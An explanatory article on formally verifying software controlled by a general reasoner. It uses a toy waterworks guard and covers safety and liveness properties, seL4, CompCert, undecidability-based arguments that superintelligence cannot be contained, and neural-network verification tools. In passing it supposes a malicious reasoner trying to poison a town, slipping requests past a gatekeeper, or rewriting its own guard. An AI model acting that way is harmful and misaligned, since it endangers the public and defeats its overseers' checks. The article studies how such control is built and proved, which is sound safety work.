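# Formal verification of software controlled by a general reasoner, and the problem of specifying "safe and normal" conditions

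## What it means to prove that a program obeys a rule

Formal verification is the practice of proving, in logic that a machine can check, that every possible run of a modelled system satisfies a stated property. Engineers use it routinely when designing integrated circuits, and *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) also lists applications to software bugs, embedded systems and security vulnerabilities. The paper describes a verification tool as taking three inputs: a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the property. The tool reports whether the property holds and, if it does not, typically supplies a counterexample, which is a run in which the property fails. A proof shows only that the modelled system satisfies its specification, the formal statement of what the system must or must not do.

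A newer question is whether anyone can prove, as a theorem about code, that software controlled by a general reasoner never breaks a given rule. A general reasoner is a component, such as a large language model, that chooses actions across many kinds of task and whose choices its designers cannot list in advance. A thermostat's designer can write out the full table of temperatures and responses, but nobody can do this for a language model that reads maintenance emails, sensor logs and a weather forecast and then decides what to do with a pump. For some rules a proof is still possible, and it can be short.

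### States, steps and runs

A waterworks invented for illustration, and far simpler than any real one, has a single tank and a single valve that connects the tank to the town's supply. A general reasoner runs the waterworks by sending requests to an ordinary control program, which handles them one at a time. The reasoner can send "open", "close", or "dose d", which adds enough chlorine to raise the chlorine concentration in the tank by d milligrams per litre (mg/L). The control program carries out a request only if it passes a check, called the guard. A request that fails the check has no effect.

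The state of this system is everything that the model records about one moment: the chlorine level c, in mg/L, and whether the valve is open or closed. A step takes the system from one state to the next, and a run is the whole sequence of states. One run might begin like this:

(0.5, closed) → (2.5, closed) → (2.5, open) → (2.3, open) → (3.3, open)

The reasoner dosed 2.0 and opened the valve, a little chlorine decayed, and the reasoner dosed another 1.0. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) describe the execution of any program in this way, as an infinite sequence of states in which one indivisible action leads from each state to the next. They treat a program that halts as repeating its last state forever. They define a property as a set of such sequences, and a program has the property if every sequence it can produce is in the set.

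The first rule for the waterworks is that if the valve is open, c is at most 4. The limit comes from an Illinois Pollution Control Board regulation, *Maximum Residual Disinfectant Levels (MRDLs)*, which caps chlorine in drinking water at 4.0 mg/L.

### Safety and liveness

Such rules are safety properties. Lamport (1977) first described the division into safety and liveness in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*. Alpern and Schneider later gave a formal definition of liveness and slightly revised the one for safety.

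A safety property has the form "this bad event never happens". Formally, if a run σ violates a safety property P, then there is some finite i such that every run beginning with the first i states of σ also violates P. A violation therefore occurs within a finite number of states and cannot be undone. Once the waterworks has entered the state (4.5, open), over-chlorinated water has gone into the pipes, and the run has broken the rule whatever happens later.

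A liveness property has the form "this good event eventually happens". Formally, every finite beginning α has some continuation β such that the whole run αβ has the property. For example, a valve that has stayed shut for a year has not violated "the valve eventually opens", because it may still open tomorrow. Adding a deadline, as in "the valve opens within a day", makes this a safety property, provided that the state includes a clock, because there is then a definite moment at which the system has failed.

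Many rules combine safety and liveness. In "the valve stays closed until a clean test result arrives, and a clean result does arrive", the first half is a safety property and the second is a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property, in their sense of the word, is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The two parts need different kinds of proof. A safety proof shows that some condition always stays true. To prove liveness, one shows that some quantity keeps falling and cannot fall forever, so the required event must eventually happen.

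A system that does nothing satisfies every safety property, as the newsletter Computer Things points out. At the waterworks, a guard that refused every "open" request would make the chlorine rule true, but the town would have no water. Logicians call such a rule vacuously true, because it holds only when the situation it describes never occurs in the model. The usual remedy is to add a liveness property, such as that the valve eventually opens. But if the proof must hold for any requests a general reasoner might make, it must also hold for a reasoner that never requests "open", so this property can't be proved. One can prove only that the guard would allow an "open" request whenever the water is within the limit. The town still depends on the reasoner to make that request when it should.

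### A proof for any request whatever

To prove a safety property, one looks for an inductive invariant, a condition that is true at the start and that every permitted step preserves. Such a condition is true in every state of every run by induction, because it holds in state 0, and if it holds in state k, it also holds in state k + 1.

Suppose that the waterworks starts with the valve closed and that the guard works as follows.

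- "Open" passes only if c is at most 4.
- "Dose d" passes if d is a non-negative number and either the valve is closed or c + d is at most 4.
- "Close" always passes.
- Anything else fails.

The natural decay of chlorine is the one change that happens without a request, and the model assumes that it only lowers c. The rule R, "if the valve is open, c is at most 4", is an inductive invariant as it stands.

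The valve is closed in the initial state, and R restricts only states in which the valve is open, so R holds there. We then assume that R holds in some state and check everything that can happen next.

1. The reasoner requests "open". If c is above 4, the guard refuses, the state stays as it was, and R still holds. If c is at most 4, the valve opens and c does not change, so R holds in the new state.
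2. The reasoner requests a dose while the valve is closed. The level may climb well past 4, but the valve is still closed, so R holds.
3. The reasoner requests a dose while the valve is open. The guard lets it through only if c + d is at most 4, and c + d is the new level. R holds.
4. The reasoner requests "close". The valve ends up closed, and R holds.
5. Chlorine decays. The valve does not move. If it is open, c was at most 4 before and is lower now.
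6. The reasoner sends something else, such as a dose of minus 3 or a paragraph of French. The guard refuses and nothing changes.

There are no other steps, so R holds in every state of every run. ∎

The proof does not depend on why the reasoner made a request, so the six cases are the same whether the reasoner is competent, confused or trying to poison the town. Verification researchers used this technique long before language models. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) verified a kernel, the most privileged part of an operating system, and had to allow for any program that people might later run on it. They modelled a user program as something that may arbitrarily change any state it can access, so their theorem covers benign, buggy and malicious programs.

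Seshia and colleagues accept that verifiers can usually treat an environment as free to do anything within stated constraints, but they doubt that this helps with a self-driving car in rush-hour traffic. If the model lets the other drivers do nearly anything, the tool reports so many accidents that would not occur that its results are useless. The waterworks is easier because the guard can refuse a request, whereas a car cannot control the vehicles around it. Their advice on what to specify does apply to the waterworks. They suggest leaving the learned component unspecified and stating a rule for the whole system, such as a minimum distance from any object. R is a rule of this kind, since it constrains the valve and the water but not the reasoner.

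Testing every sequence of requests would be impractical even if doses came only in steps of 0.1, from 0.1 to 4.0. With "open" and "close", that makes 42 possible requests and 42¹⁰ sequences of ten requests, about 17 million billion. At a million tests a second, trying them all would take more than five centuries and still wouldn't cover longer runs. The proof needs only six cases because it sorts steps by kind instead of following whole runs. It also covers doses of any size and runs of any length. However, it establishes its conclusion only for the model, while a test on the actual plant also tests the physical valve.

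### When the proof fails

Suppose now that the programmer took the rule to mean "check the chlorine before opening", and wrote a guard that checks c when the reasoner requests "open" and at no other time. Doses always pass. Five of the six cases go through as before. The third does not. With the valve open, the proof may assume that c is at most 4 and must show that c + d is at most 4, and this does not follow. Any numbers that break the inference give a counterexample:

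(3.5, closed) → (3.5, open) → (4.5, open)

The valve properly opens at 3.5, a dose of 1.0 follows, and the town gets water at 4.5. A tester who always doses before opening the valve, as a careful human operator might, would never see this. The failed case of the proof shows which kind of request causes the problem and what the guard must check to prevent it.

A failed case does not always mean that the program is faulty. Suppose the waterworks has a slower pump, so that an accepted dose waits in the pipe as a pending amount p and reaches the tank one step later. The guard accounts for this by passing "open" only if c + p is at most 4, and a dose with the valve open only if c + p + d is at most 4. No run of this system breaks R, but R is no longer an inductive invariant. In the state with the valve open, c = 3.5 and p = 1.0, R holds, but it fails in the next step when the pending chlorine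 arrives. The system can never reach that state, but R alone does not rule it out, so the induction fails.

The solution is to prove a stronger condition. Let J be "if the valve is open, c + p is at most 4". When the pending dose arrives, c goes up and p goes down by the same amount, so the sum does not change. The other cases go through much as before. Since p is never negative, J implies R. Finding the stronger condition was easy here, but in real programs it takes most of the work, because every piece of data that one part of the program relies on needs its own condition, which every other part must preserve. Klein and colleagues proved more than 150 invariants for their kernel, and these took 80% of the effort in the first and larger stage of the proof.

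### Software that people have verified

The kernel, seL4, has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. The team wrote an abstract specification of how the kernel should respond to each call and interrupt, then proved that the C code always behaves as the specification allows. The proof has 200,000 lines, written in Isabelle, a program that helps people construct formal proofs. It took about 20 person-years, of which 11 were specific to seL4 and the rest went into general tools and research. Klein and colleagues estimated that the proof for a second kernel of the same kind would take six. Design, documentation and programming bring the total for seL4 to about 25 person-years, according to Trustworthy Systems, the group behind the project.

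Before the last stage of the proof began, students using the kernel in their projects and another team moving it to a different processor had found 16 defects in the C code. The verification then found 144 more. Most were typing errors, misread specifications and similar mistakes, though many were serious enough to crash the kernel or open a security hole.

No reader could vouch for 200,000 lines of proof, so a proof of this size is made believable by a proof checker, a small program that accepts or rejects a formal proof, whoever wrote it. Isabelle can write out its proofs in a form that an independent checker can go through step by step. Readers then don't have to trust the people and tools that found the proof, because the checker will reject it if any of them made a mistake.

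The trusted base of a proof is everything, including the checker, that must be right for the proof to mean what it says but that the proof itself does not establish. For seL4 in 2009, it included the C compiler, the assembly code, the hardware and about 1,200 lines of start-up code. It also included the match between the specification and what users expect, which Klein and colleagues concede their proof does not guarantee. At the waterworks, it would include the chlorine sensor, the valve motor, and the assumptions that decay only lowers c and that nobody adds chlorine by hand. If the sensor reads 3 when the level is 5, the town drinks water at 5 even though the theorem remains true of the model.

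Researchers can shrink a trusted base by verifying parts of it. The compiler is a good candidate, because a bug in it can turn correct source code into incorrect machine code. The CompCert project built a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the generated code behaves as the source program prescribes. The original version, which translated a large subset of C for one processor family, took about three person-years and 42,000 lines in the proof assistant Coq, roughly three quarters of them proof. CompCert now accepts almost all of C and supports four processor families. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues instead proved that the seL4 kernel's binary code correctly implements its C program, which reduced the reliance on the compiler.

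The compiler must decide which values to keep in the processor's fast registers. This is a hard problem, and the usual method for solving it is difficult to prove correct, so the developers left it to unverified code and wrote a simple, verified program to check the answers. If an answer fails the check, compilation stops. The guard at the waterworks checks the reasoner's proposals in the same way. The system that produces a proposal can be arbitrarily complicated and opaque, as long as a simple program can tell an acceptable proposal from an unacceptable one.

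People wrote both proofs by hand, before AI systems could do much of the work, and the effort required limited the method to small programs of unusual importance. Both specifications also described things inside a computer, where every term has an exact meaning.

### The exception

R covers only chlorine, but the operators of the waterworks also worry about other dangers, such as a burst main, a contaminated well, or a maintenance worker inside the pipe. They cannot list every danger, so they ask for a broader rule: never open the supply valve unless conditions are safe and normal.

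Real rules have clauses like this. US drinking-water regulations limit chlorine but allow water systems to exceed the limit "to a level and for a time necessary to protect public health" (EPA, 2014). A qualified engineer can work with that wording, but a guard needs a formula that is either true or false in each state.

We call the formula N, and the guard passes "open" only if N is true. Proving that the valve never opens unless N is true at that moment is then even easier than proving R. The proof is equally easy for every N, including a formula that is always true and lets everything through. The exception condition therefore raises three questions, and answering one does not answer the others.

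- **What can be proved?** The theorem about N concerns the control program. Whether there are comparable theorems about the trained model that makes the requests, or about what happens to the water and the people who drink it, is a separate matter.
- **What does the condition mean?** Somebody has to say which states count as safe and normal, precisely enough for a machine to check, and the control program then has to find out from its instruments whether the plant is in one of them.
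- **What can the system do with the proof?** A capable reasoner might read the proof about its own control program, rely on it when planning, or want to carry it over to a new version of the code that it has written itself.

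## Whether undecidability rules such proofs out

Turing's halting theorem does not rule out the six-case proof for the waterworks. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether that program will ever stop. A short argument extends his result to rules such as R, and several authors have concluded that nobody can guarantee the safety of an advanced AI. Turing's theorem and its extension are correct, but they rule out only an algorithm that works for all programs. The six-case proof is about a single control program, written so that people could prove something about it.

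### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

A program halts on an input if it eventually stops when run on that input. An algorithm decides a question if it always stops with the correct yes-or-no answer, and a question is undecidable if no algorithm decides it. The halting problem is the question of whether any given program T halts on any given input I. Turing proved that this question is undecidable.

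Suppose some program D could decide whether any program halts on a given input. A programmer could then write a program G that takes the text of any program n and uses D to find out whether n halts when given its own text as input. If D outputs yes, G loops forever, and if D outputs no, G halts. When G is given its own text, it therefore halts if and only if D outputs that it does not. D is wrong about this case, so no such D exists.

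If T halts on I, running it will eventually show this. But no procedure can confirm every case of running forever. If one could, running it alongside T until either finished would always show whether T halts on I, which is impossible because the halting problem is undecidable.

Henry Gordon Rice generalised the result in 1953. Every program computes a partial function, which gives an output for each input on which the program halts and is undefined elsewhere. Let P be a set of partial functions that contains some, but not all, of the computable ones. Rice's theorem states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the function it computes is in P. The theorem applies only to what a program computes. An algorithm can easily decide whether a program's text is shorter than a hundred lines, for example.

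A program can break rule R before producing an output, or without ever producing one, so proving the result for R directly is simplest. Suppose a waterworks has no guard, and the control program operates the valve and the dosing pump itself. For any T and I, a programmer can write the following control program.

1. Keep the valve closed and simulate T on I in memory.
2. If the simulation ends, open the valve and add 5 mg/L of chlorine.

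R holds throughout step 1, and step 2 breaks it. The program therefore breaks R if and only if T halts on I. An algorithm that could decide, for every program, whether it ever breaks R would also decide the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026), an unreviewed preprint, gives an example that does not refer to halting. A program checks the even numbers above 2 in order and performs the forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have been unable to settle since 1742, is that no such number exists, so the program is safe if and only if the conjecture is true.

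### The argument that superintelligence cannot be contained

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021), a peer-reviewed journal article, is the best-known application of these results to AI. In its argument, M is the AI's program and D is its input, which may be as complex as the state of the world.

1. Containing the AI means blocking M whenever running it on D would harm humans, and allowing it otherwise.
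2. This requires an algorithm, Harm(M, D), that always stops and correctly answers whether M will harm humans when it runs on D.
3. A superintelligence must be able to simulate any program on any input, and its programming language includes at least one operation, HarmHumans(), that harms humans in a finite time.
4. One possible program runs T on I and then executes HarmHumans(). It harms humans if T halts on I, and otherwise does not.
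5. Harm would therefore decide the halting problem. Since nothing can, no algorithm solves the containment problem.

Steps 4 and 5 repeat the reduction above and are correct. Premise 3 is needed because the theorem would otherwise be about a checker for arbitrary code, and someone might answer that a superintelligence is one particular program. Under the premise, a single AI could behave like any program if given a suitable input, so predicting that AI would be as hard as predicting every program. Alfonseca and colleagues support the premise by pointing to the complexity of the problems people would want such a machine to solve, such as epidemics and climate change. For the same reason, they reject formal verification, which they regard as limited to narrow classes of programs and inputs.

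The title of the Max Planck Society's press text on the paper, *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, gives the strong reading, and Haider, in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, takes the result as a proof that complete control is impossible. The paper itself is more careful in places. It notes that people can predict whether some programs will halt, and it says approximate methods should work with a small but positive rate of error.

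The University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) the following month. CSER's main point is that engineers need to verify particular programs, not arbitrary ones. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. CSER also disputes premise 3, arguing that designers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines. It concedes that complex programs may still be hard to predict in practice and may have unintended consequences.

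The first reply is stronger than the second. Language models already write programs and submit them for execution, and much of their usefulness comes from this, so a guarantee that required them never to run arbitrary code would exclude many of the systems people want to use. But the waterworks does not need that restriction.

### Rejecting some safe programs

An ideal verifier would never accept an unsafe program, would always give an answer, and would accept every safe program. Undecidability means that no verifier can do all three. A verifier that rejects any program submitted without a proof can still do the first two, but it will reject some safe programs. It would reject the Goldbach program even if the conjecture is true, and the town would lose nothing. CompCert's developers made a similar choice by having the compiler stop if an answer from its unverified part fails the check.

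Pérez-Acle says such a gatekeeper can achieve a checkable list that contains every program it must allow and none that it must refuse. It may allow or refuse the programs in between. The approach is useful only if the list contains programs worth running. Designers have an advantage here that the theorems do not cover, because they can write a program and its proof together. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) draw this conclusion from Rice's theorem in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. They propose building systems only by combining components and operations from a finite set that people have proved to have the desired property.

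We can test the containment argument on the waterworks guard. Suppose the reasoner is as powerful as premise 3 requires and can run any program. It simulates T on I, and if the simulation ends, it requests "open" and then "dose 5". If c is at most 4, the guard passes the first request and refuses the second, because c + 5 is above 4. If c is above 4, the valve stays closed and the dose goes into a sealed tank. If the simulation never ends, no request arrives and the chlorine slowly decays. R holds in every case, even though nobody has determined whether T halts.

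The containment argument by Alfonseca and colleagues doesn't apply to the waterworks. In their construction, the AI's program contains the harmful operation, HarmHumans(), and executes it on reaching that line. The reasoner at the waterworks can only send requests and has no operation that puts over-chlorinated water into the pipes. Rice's theorem doesn't apply either, because it covers only properties that some programs have and others lack, and no system consisting of this guard and a reasoner breaks R.

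The guard's task is also much easier than computing Harm. Harm depends on M's entire future, while the guard only checks the next step, by comparing c + d with 4. Alfonseca and colleagues maintain that a solution to the harming problem must simulate M and predict the consequences, but the six-case proof works by induction, without simulation. In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026), Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues use the theorems of Gödel and Turing to argue that any sufficiently expressive AI will behave unpredictably. Even if they are right, the proof of R still holds, because it does not depend on predicting the reasoner.

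Melo and colleagues describe an equivalent design for neural networks. A judge function checks each output, and if the output fails, the system substitutes a fixed output that passes. They require the network always to halt, because otherwise there may be no output to check. R does not need this condition, because if the reasoner gives no output, the valve stays where it was and the chlorine level only falls. A rule such as "close the valve within a minute of an alarm" would need it, or at least a timer that closes the valve if the reasoner has not answered. Melo and colleagues consider defining the judge function the main practical difficulty, and at the waterworks this is the problem of defining N.

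A guard of this kind still does not provide containment as Alfonseca and colleagues understand it. R concerns a valve and a number, while "harms no human" covers anything a reasoner might cause, including through what it writes to the staff. To build a guard for the second rule, somebody would first have to define harm precisely, which would be just as hard even if every question about programs were decidable.

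### Newer impossibility results

Three recent preprints, none of them peer-reviewed, claim further limits. *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) proves that no AI system can be safe, trusted and an artificial general intelligence at the same time. The result depends heavily on how the paper defines these terms.

- A system is safe if it never makes a false claim. Given a problem, it either answers correctly or abstains.
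- A system is trusted if people assume that it is safe.
- A system is an AGI if, whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system can solve that problem with some probability above zero.

The proof is easiest to follow for a system A that is deterministic, always gives an answer, and has the task of determining whether programs halt on every input. We can write a program P that runs A on P's own text, loops forever if A answers "halts on every input", and stops otherwise. If A is safe, it cannot give that answer, because giving it would make it false. P therefore stops on every input. Anyone who trusts A can prove this by the same reasoning, but A can never give that answer, so by the third definition it is not an AGI.

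Panigrahy and Sharan extend the proof to systems that act randomly or may fail to answer. They also relax the definition of safety to allow the system's probabilities to be off by up to 0.25. If such a system always halts, it still always abstains on some program that provably halts with probability at least 0.99. Retraining the system to handle that program does not help, because the retrained system will abstain on another program of the same kind. The system also cannot simply assume that its answers are reliable, because Löb's theorem limits what a consistent system can prove about its own reliability.

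In this sense of "safe", a reasoner that poisoned the town would count as safe if it made no false claims. The theorem limits AI systems' ability to judge programs, which matters if people want one AI to certify all software, including software that calls that same AI. The proof of R does not require the reasoner to certify anything. The human advantage is also narrower than it sounds, since a program that consulted a human and then did the opposite would defeat the human in the same way. Panigrahy and Sharan say they are not arguing that human reasoning is generally superior, and that a system subject to their theorem could still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

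*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) uses information theory. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that outputs x, so a long string of random digits has high complexity. Hasan encodes an input, the AI's output and the policy as one string x, and writes P(x) for the statement that the output complies with the policy. Hasan proves that if a formal theory is sound and a program can list its proofs, then for all sufficiently large n, the theory cannot prove any statement of the form "P(x) and K(x) > n".

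The proof is a version of an argument by Gregory Chaitin. If the theory proved such a statement, a short program could search through all proofs, find the first one of this form, and output its x. The program needs to contain little more than the number n, which takes about log n digits to write. For large n, the program is much shorter than n, so K(x) is less than n, which contradicts the statement.

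Hasan's conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases above a given complexity does not follow from the theorem. The theorem shows that the theory cannot prove both that a case x complies and that its complexity, K(x), exceeds the given level. The obstacle is the claim about K(x), which the operators of a waterworks do not need to prove. Suppose the sensor reports c to a million random decimal places, beginning with 3.1, and the reasoner requests "open". The string that encodes this case has enormous complexity, yet the first digit is enough to prove that the request complies with R. Hasan's remedy, to attach a proof of compliance to each output, also depends on such proofs existing.

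In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) considers systems that rewrite their own code. A computable function Φ turns each program x into its successor Φ(x), and a safety property is a set of functions, as in Rice's theorem. The main theorem about self-modification is that no algorithm decides, for every x, whether x and Φ(x) are both safe or both unsafe. The theorem assumes that Φ treats programs that compute the same function alike, that Φ makes at least one safe program unsafe, and that a program that never produces any output is unsafe and stays unsafe under Φ. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping the same safety status under Φ.

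The preprint then makes the stronger claim that no algorithm can take a program already known to be safe and decide whether its successor will be safe. On this view, only a system that has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate. The preprint's own example refutes the claim. In it, a program is safe if it halts on every input, and Φ replaces each program with one that halts on no input except possibly 0. No successor is ever safe, so an algorithm can always answer no. The undecidable question in the example is whether the original program was safe, which the stronger claim takes as known.

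At the waterworks, the reasoner may rewrite itself any number of times, because the proof covers every sequence of requests, whichever version of the reasoner sends them. That proof would no longer be enough if the reasoner could also rewrite the guard. The designers can withhold that ability, or have a proof checker reject any new guard that comes without a proof of R. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that limiting the permitted modifications can avoid the theorem, though this gives up some capacity for self-improvement.

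### Every program and this program

"No method works for every program" means that each method fails on some program, which may differ from method to method. There is no single program on which every method fails, because either "always answer yes" or "always answer no" gives the right answer for it. Neither algorithm proves its answer, so whether every safe program has a proof of its safety is a separate question.

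Undecidability does not rule out safety proofs, but it does mean that every sound proof system is unable to prove some safe programs safe. If a sound system could prove the safety of every safe program, one could run any program while searching through all possible proofs about it. If the program was unsafe, the run would eventually show the violation, and if it was safe, the search would eventually find the proof. This would decide safety for all programs, which is impossible. Pérez-Acle adds that for a system whose rules take n bits to write down, one of the safe programs it cannot prove safe is about n bits long.

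"Unprovable" means unprovable in a given system. Someone can add the missing fact as an axiom, but readers must then trust it as part of the trusted base. There is no general way to tell which programs will turn out to be impossible to verify. Alfonseca and colleagues mention about 40 abstract machines, each with only five internal states, that researchers believed, but could not prove, would run forever. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled all the remaining five-state machines with a proof checked in Coq, though the halting problem remains undecidable in general.

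Hard cases may also be rare among programs that nobody designed to be hard. Pérez-Acle ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and describes the obstruction as "adversarial rather than typical". Random programs are a poor guide to what a capable reasoner might submit if it were trying to get something past a gatekeeper. But a gatekeeper that demands a proof rejects hard cases whether or not someone designed them to be hard.

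### Decidable and still too expensive

Real computers have finite memory, and operators may care only about the next ten years. Either limit makes the question decidable. A checker can find out what a program does in its first T steps by running it for that long. Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that is always correct must run for nearly T steps on some program. For some programs, then, checking ten years of operation could take about ten years on a similar computer. Panigrahy and Sharan similarly show that for any T, there is a program that a safe system cannot judge in much less than T steps, although people who trust the system have a short proof that the program does not halt in that time.

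Limiting memory does not make exhaustive checking practical, because a computer with m bits of memory has 2ᵐ possible states. Gumbau Mezquita shows that for a sufficiently expressive specification language, checking even one fixed finite system is PSPACE-hard in the worst case. No known algorithm solves such problems in polynomial time.

All of these are worst cases over many programs, and the proof of R avoids them because the guard is simple and the designers chose its checks to preserve R. It is harder to prove that a trained neural network obeys a rule. Melo and colleagues point out that an ordinary network does a fixed amount of computation on an input of fixed length, so one could decide whether it obeys a rule by trying every input. A network that reads 1,000 characters of eight bits each has 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, a number with more than 2,400 digits. A shorter proof would have to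 exploit some structure in the network, and designers cannot write that structure in line by line, because training sets the weights.

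## Proving properties of the trained model itself

After training, a neural network's weights are fixed, so the network is a long mathematical formula. Verification software can prove properties of that formula without trying every input. This works well for networks that turn a few measurements into a few scores, and the tools have become much faster since 2017. It doesn't work well for language models, partly because of their size and partly because nobody can write down the property to prove.

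### The network as a formula

A neural network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by its weights, adds up the results and a constant, and applies a simple function to the sum. A common choice is relu(z) = max(0, z), which returns z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The unit is called active when z is positive and inactive otherwise.

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) states the problem in its usual form. Given a set of inputs and a set of unsafe outputs, the verifier must show that none of the inputs produces an unsafe output.

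Suppose the waterworks has two chlorine sensors, with readings x₁ and x₂ scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A tiny network has learned to measure how far apart they are:

y = relu(x₁ − x₂) + relu(x₂ − x₁)

We want to prove that y is at most 1. The method that needs the least computation is to pass a lower and an upper bound through the formula. Since x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, the first unit's output lies between 0 and 1. The same is true of the second unit, so y lies between 0 and 2. This range is correct but too loose, because the method ignores the fact that the two units share their inputs. For y to reach 2, x₁ − x₂ would have to be 1 and −1 at the same time.

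Splitting into cases solves the problem.

1. If x₁ is at least x₂, the second unit outputs 0, so y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1.
2. If x₁ is less than x₂, the first unit outputs 0, so y = x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1.

A third method keeps track of the shared inputs without splitting. For z between −1 and 1, relu(z) is never above the straight line (z + 1)/2. Replacing both units with this line gives

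y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1

because the inputs cancel. In larger networks the lines are often too loose as well, so the best current tools use them first and split cases where they fail.

Bounds of this kind enclose the true outputs in a larger, simpler set. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that if everything in the larger set is safe, so is the network. If the set contains an unsafe output, the check is inconclusive, because the network may never produce that output. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) warns that the enclosing set can be far too large, but says that the approach works well in practice.

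Once a verifier has fixed which units are active, the rest of the formula is linear, and standard methods can settle it quickly. But each unit can be active or inactive, so n units give up to 2ⁿ cases, a number with 91 digits when n is 300. The problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth in running time in the worst case. Many units, however, never need splitting into two cases. If x₁ were always above 0.6 and x₂ always below 0.4, the first unit in the example would always be active and the second always inactive, leaving a single case.

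### Collision avoidance for aircraft

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) applied these ideas to ACAS Xu, which advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Its advice came from a table of more than 2 gigabytes, and engineers had built a prototype that replaced the table with 45 networks taking up less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 relu units in six layers. It takes five numbers describing the distance, angles and speeds of the two aircraft, and scores five recommendations: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system gives the recommendation with the lowest score.

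The Reluplex algorithm extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving systems of linear inequalities. It searches for an input that would break the property, and temporarily lets a unit's input and output violate the relu formula. It then repairs the violations one at a time, and splits a unit into two cases only after repairing it five times. Often only about 10% of the units needed splitting. On eight simple test problems with a limit of four hours each, Reluplex solved all eight, most in under ten seconds, while the best general-purpose solver solved three.

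Katz and colleagues then checked ten realistic properties. One was that a network never recommends "clear of conflict" in certain encounters where the other aircraft is directly ahead. Reluplex proved this for 42 networks in just under eight hours in total. Another property took four and a half days for 41 networks, and the tool timed out on the other four. Reluplex also found an input on which one network's output differed from the original table, a fault the developers planned to correct by retraining.

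One property required that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. It failed on 35 networks because they tend to repeat their previous advice. On reflection this behaviour was acceptable, so the tool had found a mistake in the specification.

The theorems concern only the scores. Katz and colleagues left to future work the proof that aircraft following the advice would actually stay apart.

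### What current tools can verify

Researchers compare their tools every year at the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports eight teams and 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports 13 tools and 30 sets.

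α,β-CROWN, which combines straight-line bounds with case splitting and runs on graphics processors, won the competition. In the main track it solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Vibecheck, which its developers produced in two months using Claude Code, an AI programming tool, came a close second. Both tools and a third, PyRAT, solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds each, many of them in only a few seconds. The properties held in 139 cases and failed in 47.

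The largest network in the competition was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Each of its 18 problems was to determine whether changing the brightness of some pixels, from one to all 150,528, could change the classification. α,β-CROWN proved in every case that it could not. The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty, though. Another set used two vision transformers, which have the same basic design as language models but only about 70,000 parameters and two or three layers. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 properties in this set, even though each pixel could change by only 1/255 of its range. The set excluded easy cases by design.

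Many of the properties concern robustness, meaning that small changes to an input do not change the answer. Others limit the output for a given range of inputs, or require a larger input to give a larger output. Some require a network's proposed settings for a power grid to stay within the grid's physical limits, or a network that controls a small drone to keep it stable. In every case, inequalities between numbers define both the permitted inputs and the required outputs. If a small network set the chlorine dose at the waterworks, the operators could probably prove that its output never exceeds 0.5 mg/L when the reading is above 3.5.

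These results have a larger trusted base than the seL4 proof because no independent checker goes through them. The verifiers are complicated programs and sometimes make mistakes. Ladner and colleagues penalised α,β-CROWN once and fourth-placed NeuralSAT 94 times for results that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Another tool, ACT, reported proving all 200 transformer properties. That may be true, but the set contains almost no properties known to be false, so it would be unlikely to expose a faulty verifier. The organisers hope eventually to require a checkable proof for each positive result. Many verification methods also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round the results of the network's calculations, so a property that holds by a tiny margin in theory may fail on the actual machine.

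### Why language models are harder

Size is an obstacle. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tried to show that GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, keeps the same most likely next token (a word or part of one) when its input changes very slightly. At one level of disturbance, the method certified 40% of 50 samples. The researchers doubled an error term because multiplying it by 1.5 had produced some false certificates. Since they chose the larger multiplier to remove the errors they had observed, the result is not a proof.

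A verifier also cannot try every possible text, because there are far too many. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier instead needs a compact description of the permitted inputs, such as a grammar. Nobody has such a description for the emails that might arrive at a waterworks.

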